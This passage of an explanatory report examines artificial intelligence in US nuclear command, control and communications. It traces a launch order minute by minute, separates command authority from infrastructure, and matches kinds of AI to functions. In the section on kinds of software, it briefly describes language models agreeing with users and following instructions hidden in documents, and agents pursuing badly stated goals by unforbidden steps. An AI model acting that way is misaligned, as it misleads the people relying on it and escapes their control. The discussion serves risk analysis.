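# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications: separating command functions from technical infrastructure

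## Background: the path of a nuclear order and the kinds of AI

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, radio links, computers, command posts, people and procedures used to exercise that authority. In the United States, only the president has the authority to order a nuclear strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces this rule to NSC-30, a paper adopted by the National Security Council in 1948 that left the decision to the president. Senior officers may advise, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), they must then transmit and carry out whatever the president orders.

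Estimates of the number of separate systems used for nuclear command, control and communications vary. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, put the number at up to 160, depending on who is counting, while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250. The primer also cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that sustaining and modernizing the systems will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Computers have done part of the work since the 1950s. The current argument about artificial intelligence is over which other parts they should do, and with what kind of software.

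### Four parts and the always/never rule

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the system into four parts. Sensors are the infrared satellites and ground radars that watch for missile launches. Command posts are the rooms and aircraft where people assess a warning, confer and issue orders. Transport is the cables, radios and satellites that carry warning data to the president and the president's orders to the forces. The fourth part is the forces, which in Larsen's 2019 count were 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, 14 Ohio-class submarines and about 66 bombers.

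The actual system is messier than the four-part scheme suggests. Larsen recounts how the Air Force and the Navy built incompatible networks that could reach only their own forces, and how the Air Force added a new system whenever someone identified a new need. Larsen calls the result a "spaghetti bowl" that no rational analyst would have designed. The four parts are still useful for following the path of an order.

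All four have to satisfy two demands at once. Positive control means that the weapons will always work when the president properly orders their use, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the pair the "always/never rule". The two demands are in tension. For example, a lock that needs a code helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also adds one more thing that can go wrong when the order is genuine.

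The rule does not prevent a launch based on a false warning. Suppose a false alarm misleads a president into ordering a launch, and the crews carry it out perfectly. The weapons work when ordered and nobody uses them without authority, so both halves of the rule hold, yet the outcome is a catastrophe. Codes and locks cannot prevent this failure because they establish who gave the order, not whether the president had good reason to give it. Protection has to come earlier, from the quality of the warning and from the time and advice available to the person deciding.

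### One attack, minute by minute

Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. The times below come mostly from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and former missile launch officer. The timetable is an analyst's estimate, not an official schedule.

About one minute after launch, an American infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of a rising missile, whose engines burn for four to seven minutes. The data go immediately to warning teams at several sites. The most important are at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for the nuclear forces. By about minute four, these teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening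 Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that some event requires the teams' attention every day, often a civilian or military missile launch abroad, and that they have three minutes to make a preliminary assessment.

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect senior advisers to an emergency conference call between minutes four and nine. Traditionally, NORAD's warning reaches the president through the secretary of defense and the Pentagon's command center. STRATCOM now often starts the conference itself, and its commander might telephone the president directly. About a dozen officials should be on the line, including the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some have failed to join in time in exercises and in real incidents, and Blair reports cases in which none did, leaving the president alone with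 the head of STRATCOM. The secretary of defense cannot veto the order and does not confirm it.

Around minute nine, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, including the expected civilian deaths in Russia, and makes a recommendation. The briefing takes about a minute in the 2019 timetable, but may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, according to Blair's 2018 account.

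Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. They detect radio echoes instead of heat, so they check the earlier warning by a different physical principle. The warning teams confirm the attack, and computers refine the predicted points of impact. On Blair's timetable, the president therefore hears the options before the radars have confirmed anything. A person still makes the formal judgment that an attack on North America is under way. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, that judgment combines sensor data with the NORAD commander's view of whether those data are valid.

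The president deliberates until about minute 17. Published figures for the time available differ considerably. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's figure of at most ten minutes. The 2019 timetable leaves seven, and in 2018 Blair wrote of six or less. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. All are estimates, and much of the gap seems to come from where the count starts. Blair includes time when the radars are still confirming the attack, while Lewis subtracts the time it takes to establish that the attack is real. A president on Blair's timetable who waited until minute 15 for radar confirmation would have two minutes left, about what Lewis allows.

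At minute 17 the president tells the Pentagon war room, part of the National Military Command Center, which option to execute. An officer there asks the president to prove their identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This takes a few seconds. Between minutes 18 and 20 the war room composes and sends the emergency action message, the coded order to the forces. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that show the order is authentic. It goes out over several channels at once, directly to the crews and to their commanders.

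STRATCOM then retransmits the message. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM staff mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

If the war room were out of action, several other posts could send the message. An alternate command center inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania is formally next in line, though Blair expected STRATCOM's headquarters near Omaha to take over in practice, because it is always on high alert and better equipped. Aircraft provide further backup. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can launch the silo missiles by radio. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, is a flying command center for the president and the secretary of defense.

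Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times, but they seem to have confused being on alert with being in flight. According to the U.S. Air Force's *E-4B* fact sheet, at least one aircraft is on alert around the clock at one of many bases. The Department of Defense describes an aircraft ready to take off within minutes, and Blair described it as being on runway alert. Air Force Global Strike Command has only four aircraft from the 1970s for the mission, which would be hard to reconcile with keeping one always in the air. The mistake may come from the Cold War, when a different set of command aircraft kept a continuous airborne watch in a mission called Looking Glass.

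The message reaches the crews at about minute 20, and they compare its codes with sealed ones they hold. The three forces then move at very different speeds. Missile crews set the targets, unlock the selected missiles and send the launch signals by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes.

Submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, each launching one missile every 15 seconds. Sources seem to disagree about whether a submarine would surface first. Blair wrote that submarines would surface to confirm an order that arrived without any earlier rise in alert. Hays insists that they do not surface to receive an order, because that would give away their position, and that they rely on very low radio frequencies that penetrate seawater. Blair and Hays could both be right, since receiving an order and confirming it are different acts. Blair's 2019 timetable has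 no surfacing step.

Bombers based in the United States reach their firing points 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch, but only if they were already armed. They are not armed in peacetime, and Blair estimated that loading the weapons would take 12 to 24 hours.

The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30. The last American silo missile leaves at minute 27, so on these figures the margin is zero to three minutes. The submarines fire after the first warheads have landed, but they lose little by waiting. Speed therefore matters mainly for the missiles in silos and for command posts that might not survive.

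Sources disagree about whether the president really has to hurry. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that no rule requires a launch on warning. Policy lets the president "ride out" an attack and answer with the forces that survive, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Blair does not deny that the president is formally free to wait, but thinks that procedure leaves little room to do so. Blair cites General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the military never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level, and adds that presidents were still pressed for a quick answer in exercises. The two accounts are compatible, because a president may be free to wait and still face a conference designed to produce a quick decision. However, Blair's evidence on exercises is from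 2018 or earlier, and outsiders cannot easily check whether practice has changed since.

Other attacks would leave less time to decide than this one. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in 15 minutes, before the president in Blair's scenario announces a decision. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) named an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

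### Automation since the 1950s

Machines have long done much of the work at the two ends of this sequence, where they detect missiles, compute trajectories and transmit messages, while people have done the assessing, advising, deciding and ordering in the middle.

For more than a decade after the first atomic bomb, there was little to automate. Larsen describes a plan that depended on commercial telephone lines and long-range radio to alert the bomber bases. In 1955 the United States and Canada began building the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of 57 Arctic radar stations to detect Soviet bombers. In the same decade the Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks. SAGE computers used radar reports to track aircraft and displayed the tracks to operators, who decided how to respond and directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

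By 1957 the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile that could arrive in under half an hour and that the Arctic radars could not detect. The Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of very large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that covered the polar routes. Cortino and Murphy date its completion to 1961, Hays to 1967. Hays also writes that its designers first had bombers in mind, but that description fits SAGE better than a system named for ballistic missile warning.

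In 1970 the Air Force launched the first Defense Support Program satellite, which detected missile launches by their heat. This moved the earliest warning from the middle of a missile's flight to its first minutes. Its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, has been going into orbit since 2011 and also detects launches by their heat, at minute one of the timeline above.

Each step gave machines more of the detecting and calculating, but American planners kept that work separate from the weapons. The computers that tracked missiles had no independent link to the forces that would retaliate. Hays notes that NORAD did the sensing while a separate organization, Strategic Air Command, would carry out any response, a division meant to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

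### Five kinds of software

People use "AI" for everything from the trajectory software of the 1960s to systems that write and run their own programs. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the AI that has entered NC3 so far as narrow, meaning that each tool is built for one task within fixed limits. Dumbacher adds that most of the present modernization replaces analog equipment with digital and need not involve machine learning. Dumbacher considers planning, early warning and the merging of intelligence data the likely exceptions, though this is an expert's inference rather than a list of fielded systems.

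A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance, for example that a heat source of a certain brightness on a certain path counts as a launch. Mishra and Reiner put missile early warning in this class, with human operators validating the result. The same input always gives the same output. The system needs no training data, although its makers want recorded or simulated cases to set the thresholds. Engineers can read the rules, run them on known cases and, for small programs, prove that some outputs can never occur. Errors arise from situations that nobody foresaw, or from bad data that the software processes as instructed. A training tape at NORAD in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 led to false warnings of a Soviet attack. Expert systems, which apply a specialist's written rules to a store of facts, are also rule-based. The classic kind improves only when somebody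 edits the rules, although Mishra and Reiner describe expert systems as improving with experience.

Classical machine learning fits a fairly simple statistical model to past examples, using features that people selected. A maintenance model might learn from temperature, vibration and hours of use which pumps are about to fail. Once its makers freeze the model, its output is repeatable. A few thousand labelled examples can be enough to train it, and the usual test is to hold some back and count the model's misses and false alarms on them. Such a model goes wrong when new cases differ from its examples, for instance when a new type of pump comes into service. Attack warning has a severe shortage of examples because nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at the United States. A model would have to learn from test launches and simulations, and Dumbacher identifies creating good training data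 for early warning as a notable challenge.

In deep learning, the model is a many-layered neural network that learns its own features from raw data such as images, radar returns or underwater sound. It usually needs far more examples than a classical model. A frozen network also normally gives the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical differences between machines, but this repeatability does not make it predictable or guarantee safety. A network may consistently classify an image correctly yet misclassify a copy with changes too slight for a person to see. Nobody can read its millions of learned numbers as rules, so testers measure its error rates on fresh data and deliberately try to fool it. Its characteristic failure is a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar input. Mishra and Reiner report that security planners have favoured systems whose reasoning they could follow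 and verify. A deep network meets that standard poorly, even when its output is repeatable.

A language model is a very large deep network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. The same model can summarize reports, translate intercepts or compare plans. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Operators can reduce the randomness, but a small change of wording may still change the reply. Testers use large sets of questions and teams who try to provoke bad behaviour, but neither method comes close to covering all possible inputs, because almost any text can be an input. The typical failures are making fluent but false statements, agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, and following instructions that someone has hidden in a document the model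 reads. All three are hard to spot quickly because the wrong answer looks just like a right one.

An AI agent is usually a language model with tools and permission to take successive steps without a person prompting each one. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans the next, perhaps searching a database, running a program and sending a message. Two runs of the same task can diverge early and produce very different results, so repeatability is low. Besides the model's training data, an agent needs live access to the systems it works on. Testers have to run whole tasks in a realistic copy of those systems and examine the record of actions as well as the final answer. Small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time, if the errors are independent and it corrects none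 of them. It can also pursue a badly stated goal by steps that nobody thought to forbid, and it may act on a mistake before a person sees it. Mishra and Reiner expect teams of such agents to merge intelligence and generate courses of action for military commanders within four or five years.

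## What NC2 and NC3 mean, and where the line falls

An AI agent that helps write a war plan could count as part of nuclear command or as part of the equipment that serves it. The US military calls the first NC2 and the second NC3, and has published definitions of both. But officials and analysts use the terms loosely, so "AI is entering NC3" can mean very different things depending on the writer.

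### The published definitions

Most writers take their definitions from the *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, a guide that a Pentagon office revises every few years. The 2016 edition, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Deterrence*, defines NC2 as the president's "exercise of authority and direction, through established command lines, over nuclear weapon operations". It adds that the president does this as chief executive and head of state. The 2020 edition keeps that wording in its main text.

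The wording omits the president's role as commander in chief, which matters most during an attack. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) includes it, saying that the president directs the armed forces' nuclear operations as commander in chief, the government work that supports them as chief executive, and any necessary dealings with other countries as head of state. Under this fuller definition, NC2 covers much more than the launch order. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, gives examples of the two wider roles. As chief executive, the president oversees the Department of Energy's production of warheads, the Department of Justice's legal review of their use and the Department of State's negotiation of arms control treaties. As head of state, the president is responsible for alliances, discussions with other governments and diplomatic signals.

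The same glossary defines NC3 as the "facilities, equipment, communications, procedures, and personnel" that let people carry out the president's nuclear direction.

Neither definition is binding. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020) calls the book unofficial and "neither authoritative nor directive". The department's formal instruction on the subject, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015), is a controlled document that the public cannot read, so outsiders who debate the exact wording are working from a summary.

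### Two different lists of five functions

The 2016 edition also divides the work into five functions. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, lists a different set of five, which Jones and the think tank CSIS both reproduce.

| Function in the handbook | What it covers | Nearest item in the 2018 review |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Gathering, assessing and sharing information on friendly and enemy forces, possible targets, new nuclear powers and world events | Detection, warning and attack characterization |
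| Planning | Writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons, and for the operations that support their use | Adaptive nuclear planning |
| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | Decision-making conferencing |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop, destroy or disable the weapons | Receiving presidential orders, and part of managing and directing forces |
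| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | The rest of managing and directing forces |

Only planning matches closely between the two lists. Situation monitoring is much broader than attack warning, since the Department of Defense's 2016 edition includes news networks, weather forecasts and crowdsourced data among the sources commanders should follow. The review also combines force management and force direction into one item but lists the receipt of orders separately, so it still has five items.

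The lists probably differ because the handbook mostly names work that people do, while the review names services that a system has to provide. Decision-making and conferencing show the difference best, because a telephone system can provide a conference but cannot make a decision. A reader needs to know whether a proposal to use AI "for decision-making" means clearer calls or a program that recommends targets.

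Authors also disagree about whether the handbook's five functions belong to NC2 or NC3. The 2016 edition calls them NC2 functions, although earlier in the same chapter it lists nearly the same functions under NC3. In the 2020 edition, the Department of Defense assigns them to NC3, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020) assigns them to NC2. Cortino and Murphy (2026) present them as NC3 functions, with definitions very close to those the 2016 edition gave for NC2.

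### Ways and means

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes the neatest attempt to separate the terms. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. On this reading, NC2 is the five functions that the president and the commanders perform, and NC3 is what they use to perform them. The word "means" comes from an Air Force instruction on NC3, while "ways" seems to be Shanahan's addition. The scheme is a little circular, because the end that both are supposed to serve is continuous, survivable and secure "nuclear command and control", which is what NC2 stands for.

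The distinction between NC2 and NC3 is still useful because it separates questions about AI in the equipment from questions about AI in the exercise of authority. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal NC2 decision procedures. In the same year, Mishra and Reiner described narrow AI as already present in NC3. Much of this disagreement seems to be about the definition of AI, since Mishra and Reiner include rule-based missile warning and Shanahan apparently does not.

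The doctrinal definitions of NC2 and NC3 overlap, although Shanahan calls them clear. The "means" in the official definition of NC3 include procedures and personnel as well as machines. The Department of Defense counts operators, guards and maintenance crews as NC3 personnel, and says that NC3 procedures support the president and the secretary of defense in exercising command. A rule about who may confirm an order is therefore an NC3 procedure, but it is also part of how the president exercises authority, which is the definition of NC2.

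Another official term, the Nuclear Command and Control System, adds to the confusion. In the 2016 edition, this system works through NC2 and NC3 together. In the 2020 edition, its two main components are NC3 and a separate one for weapon safety, security and incident response, while NC2 appears in the explanation of NC3. The 2020 glossary defines the system as a collection of activities, processes and procedures, but a passage of joint military doctrine quoted by the U.S. Air Force describes it as a set of communications components. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an aerospace think tank, uses the phrase "activities, processes, and procedures" to explain NC3.

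Some experts do not separate the terms. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear programs, uses NC2 for the whole system, including its satellites, radars and radio links. According to Jones, a Virginia Tech research group found in 2015 that operational and policy staff in the United States used different terminology.

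Analysts thus separate authority from infrastructure more cleanly than the doctrine does. Jerome Conley defined the split more precisely in a 2007 framework, which Jones describes. He crossed the distinction between positive and negative control with one between procedural controls (plans, doctrine and training) and technical controls (equipment).

| | Negative control | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
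| Procedural | Two-person rule; storing warheads apart from missiles | Delegating launch authority; putting bombers on airborne alert |
| Technical | Mechanical and electronic locks | Hardened communications; mobile command posts |

The Virginia Tech group thought the grid useful for describing one country but poor for judging stability between countries. It can miss how a state changes its controls as a crisis begins, and it does not weight its entries. Its main weakness for deciding where software belongs is that it sorts controls as they stand, without showing what happens when a machine takes over part of a procedure.

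A substitution test helps separate command functions from technical infrastructure. The test is whether anyone would gain or lose a say in what happens if one part of the system were replaced with another that passes on the same messages just as reliably. Replacing a copper cable with optical fiber doesn't change anyone's say. But replacing an officer who can refuse with a program that cannot removes the officer's say, even if every message still arrives on time.

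### Four cases on the line

The two-person rule requires at least two people for sensitive work on nuclear weapons. Harvey applies it to any maintenance, logistics or operational activity involving warheads and counts it as a feature of NC2. The U.S. Air Force treats it as a safety measure, and the glossary's mention of "procedures" would make it NC3. Under the substitution test, it belongs to NC2. If a program took over one officer's part in a launch and always agreed with the other officer, the equipment would work as before, but one person would hold a power that the rule denies to anyone acting alone.

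The coded lock on a weapon is hardware, and Conley files locks under technical controls. The Department of Defense's 2016 edition, however, discusses warhead locks under force direction, which it calls an NC2 function. Classification is easier if the lock and the code are considered separately. The lock is NC3, because engineers can install a better one without changing anyone's authority. Deciding who holds the code and when they may release it is NC2. Software that checks whether the lock is working is therefore NC3, while software that decides when to release the code is NC2, even if both run on the same computer.

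Drafting an order is harder to classify. Suppose the president chooses an option and a program then writes the emergency action message. If the options are numbered and the program copies the number into a fixed form, it is doing clerical work, and an officer can quickly check the result. But Harvey argues that future presidents will face less of a "multiple choice test", as in the Cold War, and more of an "essay test", with nuclear, conventional and cyber responses all under consideration. A president might then ask for a strike that avoids a certain city or waits for an ally's reply. Turning that request into targets and times requires interpretation, so the person or program that does this makes part of the decision.

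The same program could be NC3 when given one kind of order and exercise some NC2 authority when given another, even though a human has nominally made the decision in both cases. Staff officers also interpret their superiors' wishes, but an officer can ask what the president meant, while a program might fill in missing details without showing that the order had left them out. Having the president or a senior officer approve the finished text would help only if they had time to compare it with what the president wanted.

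The conference link is the hardest case. It is NC3 by any official definition, and replacing it with a better one changes nobody's legal powers. But in some of the cases Blair reported, only the head of STRATCOM joined the president in time, so the state of the connections determined whose advice the president would hear. "Right now, to whom am I talking?" is on Harvey's list of questions a president would ask in a modern nuclear crisis.

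Under the substitution test, a link that connects everyone equally well is infrastructure, but a rule for sharing scarce capacity is not, because someone has to choose whether the secretary of state or a regional commander gets the last good channel. If software makes that choice during a crisis, it influences the advice the decision-maker receives without changing who has formal authority to decide. A check that looked only at who gives the order would miss this influence.

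### Who is responsible in the United States

The path of authority and the path of the message also differ. According to the U.S. Air Force, an order to use nuclear weapons passes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the combatant commanders, and from them to the forces. In Blair's account, the coded message itself goes to the crews and their commanders at the same time.

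STRATCOM's commander keeps tactical control of the strategic nuclear forces once they are ready for use, and the command's planners work out strikes down to the individual sortie. However, during a nuclear strike the commander has no authority over the weapons assigned to US Air Forces in Europe. Air Force Global Strike Command has administrative control of the E-4B command aircraft, STRATCOM has operational control of those not on alert, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has operational control of the one that is. When an E-4B goes on alert, operational control therefore passes from STRATCOM to the chairman, with no change to the aircraft's equipment.

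Responsibility for the equipment is even more scattered. The Department of Defense's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control System Support Staff (NSS)* names the secretary of defense as executive agent for the whole command and control system. Harvey writes that the Air Force, Navy, Army and Defense Information Systems Agency divide the job of overseeing purchases of the major parts. The Space Force is now responsible for the new warning and communications satellites, as Cortino and Murphy describe. The White House owns and manages the president's own crisis system, but the Pentagon pays for most of it. Harvey says this arrangement has complicated the crisis system's connection to the rest of the command and control system, particularly for crisis communications. The conference link in the fourth case crosses that connection.

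In July 2018 the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs tried to impose some order by making STRATCOM's commander the lead for the NC3 enterprise. The Department of Defense lists the added responsibilities as operations, requirements, and systems engineering and integration. The list does not include buying the systems, and a separate portfolio manager under the Pentagon's acquisition chief oversees the approved programs. In 2019 Harvey thought it was too early to judge the change. By 2026 Cortino and Murphy thought the problem of divided responsibility was partly solved, but noted that the modernization programs were still over budget and behind schedule.

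Since 2018, the same officer has advised the president, commanded most of the nuclear forces and set requirements for the machines used in both jobs. This should make it easier to fit an AI tool to the people who will use it. It also gives the main user a large say in what the tool should do, so a reviewer from outside the command would be valuable.

Divided ownership also helps explain why sources disagree on the number of systems. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100. Larsen gives a national figure of up to 160, and Cortino and Murphy give more than 250. Cortino and Murphy count individual "components", which include radars, command posts and receiving terminals, so their higher figure doesn't show that the system grew by half in seven years. The U.S. Air Force manages its NC3 terminals, radios and support equipment as a single weapon system, so the same hardware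 could count as one system or as dozens. Totals also depend on whether they include equipment that serves conventional forces as well, and a total without a stated unit shows only that there are many systems.

### Authority in other nuclear-armed states

The American definition of NC2 refers specifically to the president, so it does not transfer directly to other countries. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) counts nine states with nuclear weapons but fourteen with NC3 systems. The other five are probably the NATO countries usually thought to host American nuclear bombs. If so, they have some NC3 systems but no authority to order a nuclear strike, which is about as clear a separation of NC3 from NC2 as exists anywhere.

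Britain and France, like the United States, each place the decision with one political leader, the British prime minister and the French president. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, describes a British system built around missile submarines, with several radio paths and its own encryption so that the prime minister can always reach the submarines. Each prime minister also writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so that the commanders have the prime minister's instructions even if those links fail.

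Russia's president has the authority to order nuclear use, but the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff are also believed to have terminals in the command network. Public evidence does not make clear whether the president could send an order without them. In China, authority lies with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's highest military body, which the party leader chairs. It is also not publicly known how far the chairman could act without the other members.

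India's Nuclear Command Authority has a political council under the prime minister, which alone can authorize nuclear use, and an executive council under the national security adviser. Pakistan's National Command Authority includes the prime minister, senior ministers and military chiefs. According to Wikipedia's *Nuclear command and control*, it oversees research and development as well as deployment and operational command, so its responsibilities fall on both sides of the American line between NC2 and NC3.

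Conley expected newer nuclear states to rely more on procedures than on technical controls, because they have less money and expertise. Where a council holds the authority, as in New Delhi or Islamabad, a dropped conference call could remove someone who takes part in the decision itself, whereas in Washington it can leave the president without an adviser. The council's rules for absences would then determine whether the remaining members could still give a valid order.

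## Which kind of AI suits which function

The term "AI in nuclear command and control" covers uses ranging from an automated decision to launch, which, Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, nobody has seriously proposed, to auto-complete in the word processors that staff use to write reports about nuclear forces. A blanket rule would either forbid auto-complete or permit automated launch. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes, and whether AI is suitable depends on both the job and the software.

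### The argument in four steps

1. The functions make different demands on software. They differ in the cost of an error, the time people have to check an output, the supply of real examples, the ease of telling whether an output is right, and the chances an enemy has to tamper with the input.
2. Kinds of AI differ in repeatability, testability (how well engineers can establish beforehand what the software will do) and breadth (how many sorts of task and input it can handle).
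3. Each demand makes certain properties matter more. If nobody will have time to check an output, the checking has to happen before installation, so testability is vital. If real examples are scarce, a learned model has little to learn from and testers have little to test it on. If an enemy can shape the input, breadth becomes a weakness, because software that accepts almost anything gives the enemy more ways to mislead it.
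4. A kind of AI can therefore suit one function and be unfit for another, so nobody can sensibly approve or reject "AI in NC3" as a whole.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, and two objections to it have some force. A critic could accept that functions and software both vary but argue that one kind of software is now best for every function. A critic could also argue that the functions are so closely linked that an error in one will spread to the others, which would make it unsafe to assess each function separately.

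### The five criteria applied

The table applies the criteria to the five functions and the two technical layers. Situation monitoring has two rows because attack warning differs so much from the rest of it. The ratings are unofficial and inferred from public descriptions of the American system.

| Function or layer | Cost of an error | Time to check | Real examples | Checking an output | Exposure to deception | Suitable kind | Main reason |
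|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Usually small | Days or weeks | Many for common parts | Easy: inspect the part | Low | Classical machine learning for faults; rules for schedules | Mechanics can check an alert before acting on it |
| Situation monitoring: attack warning | Catastrophic | Minutes | Test launches, no attacks | Hard until a second sensor reports | High | Rule-based detection, with learned models as an extra check | Nobody can test a learned model on real attacks |
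| Situation monitoring: the rest | Moderate to high | Hours or days | Many | Fairly hard | High | Deep learning for images; language models for text | Analysts cannot read everything but have time to check what matters |
| Planning | High | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis | Many plans, almost no outcomes | Easy for routes, hard for enemy reactions | Moderate | Rule-based optimization; language models to search documents in peacetime | Planners can recalculate a route but cannot verify a forecast of the enemy's response |
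| Decision-making | Catastrophic | Minutes | Almost none | No agreed right answer | High | None for the choice; rule-based displays of information | Testers have no correct answer to test against |
| Force direction | Catastrophic | Seconds or minutes | Many drills | Easy: codes match or they do not | High | Rule-based only | Engineers can specify the correct outputs in advance |
| Communications layer | High | Seconds | Many in peacetime, few under nuclear conditions | Easy to confirm receipt | High | Rule-based routing; machine learning to spot faults and jamming | Fixed rules can stop software from dropping a commander to save capacity |
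| Computing layer | Moderate to high | Seconds to days | Many from ordinary networks | Fairly easy on a test copy | High | Machine learning to flag intrusions; language models to look for flaws in copied code | Engineers can try a change before it reaches the live system |

The choice of AI for a function depends on whether its output can be checked against a correct answer, as well as on how much harm an error could do. Errors in decision-making and force direction can both be catastrophic, and both functions allow very little time. In force direction, a terminal can compare an order's codes with the correct ones, and any two competent engineers would agree on the result. No such comparison exists for deciding whether to fire. Software can therefore do most of the work of checking an order, but it should have no part in that decision.

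AI seems likely to be adopted first in some of the areas least suited to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* expects it initially in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) expects both the most AI and the highest risk in strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (revising target lists as new intelligence arrives). Heavy use and high risk probably coincide because time pressure makes AI attractive and also makes its output harder to check.

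### Force management, the easiest case

Force management includes maintaining equipment, and predicting equipment failures is among the safest uses of machine learning in the nuclear system. For example, a classical model could estimate the probability that each cooling pump at a set of radar sites will fail within a month, and mechanics would inspect any pump whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

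Suppose 10 of 1,000 pumps will fail next month. A model that catches 90 percent of the failing pumps and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones will produce about 59 alerts, about 50 of them false, and will miss one failing pump. The model is worth using if an inspection takes an hour and each site has a spare pump. The same error rates would be intolerable in attack warning, because there are no real attacks on a normal day and every alert would be false.

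Different nuclear equipment needs different inspection thresholds, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a needless inspection. If a missed fault is 99 times as harmful, mechanics should inspect any part with more than a 1 percent chance of failing, provided that inspection reliably prevents the failure. A missed fault in one Minuteman III disables a quarter of one percent of the silo missiles, while one in an E-4B command aircraft disables a quarter of the fleet, perhaps including the aircraft on alert. But a false alarm about an E-4B is also serious, because it takes a healthy aircraft out of service.

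The number of real examples varies widely by equipment. A fleet of four E-4Bs produces few failures to learn from. Airline records of the Boeing 747 could help with the engines, but not with radios hardened against nuclear effects. Lin also cites the Air Force's 2023 choice of an AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as its system of record, but that alone does not show that the program covers nuclear equipment.

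When a mechanic replaces a part that a maintenance model flagged, nobody learns whether the part would have failed. A model that flags healthy parts could therefore appear to prevent failures. Maintenance crews can correct for this by bench-testing some of the removed parts.

Scheduling the repairs calls for different software. Commanders can state most of the requirements as rules, for example that two radars covering the same approach must never be out of service together. An optimization program can look for the cheapest schedule that follows all the rules, and a second, very simple program can check the result. A learned model could produce a first draft, but it should not be allowed to relax a rule because past schedulers sometimes did.

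Even maintenance AI could mislead a commander if it is used to track readiness. Suppose a new batch of sensors reads slightly too high, and the model wrongly flags a component in 50 missiles. In peacetime, this would mean extra work for the mechanics. In a crisis, the STRATCOM commander could see an eighth of the silo force listed as unavailable, and that number could reach the president during the options briefing. Corrupted data could also make broken missiles appear ready.

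The first error is fairly easy to remedy. The display should show "failed" separately from "predicted to fail", and an officer should confirm any sudden change with the missile crews. Corrupted data is harder to catch because nothing looks unusual, so finding it requires routine spot checks.

Monitoring the health of warning sensors raises a similar problem. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests using AI to spot patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. This is a maintenance task until a sensor reports a missile. From then on, the warning becomes more credible if the program classifies the sensor as healthy, while officers could dismiss a real attack if it classifies the sensor as faulty. The program therefore needs the stricter testing required for attack assessment, because its output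 is now part of that assessment.

### Hays's risk levels and Lin's principles

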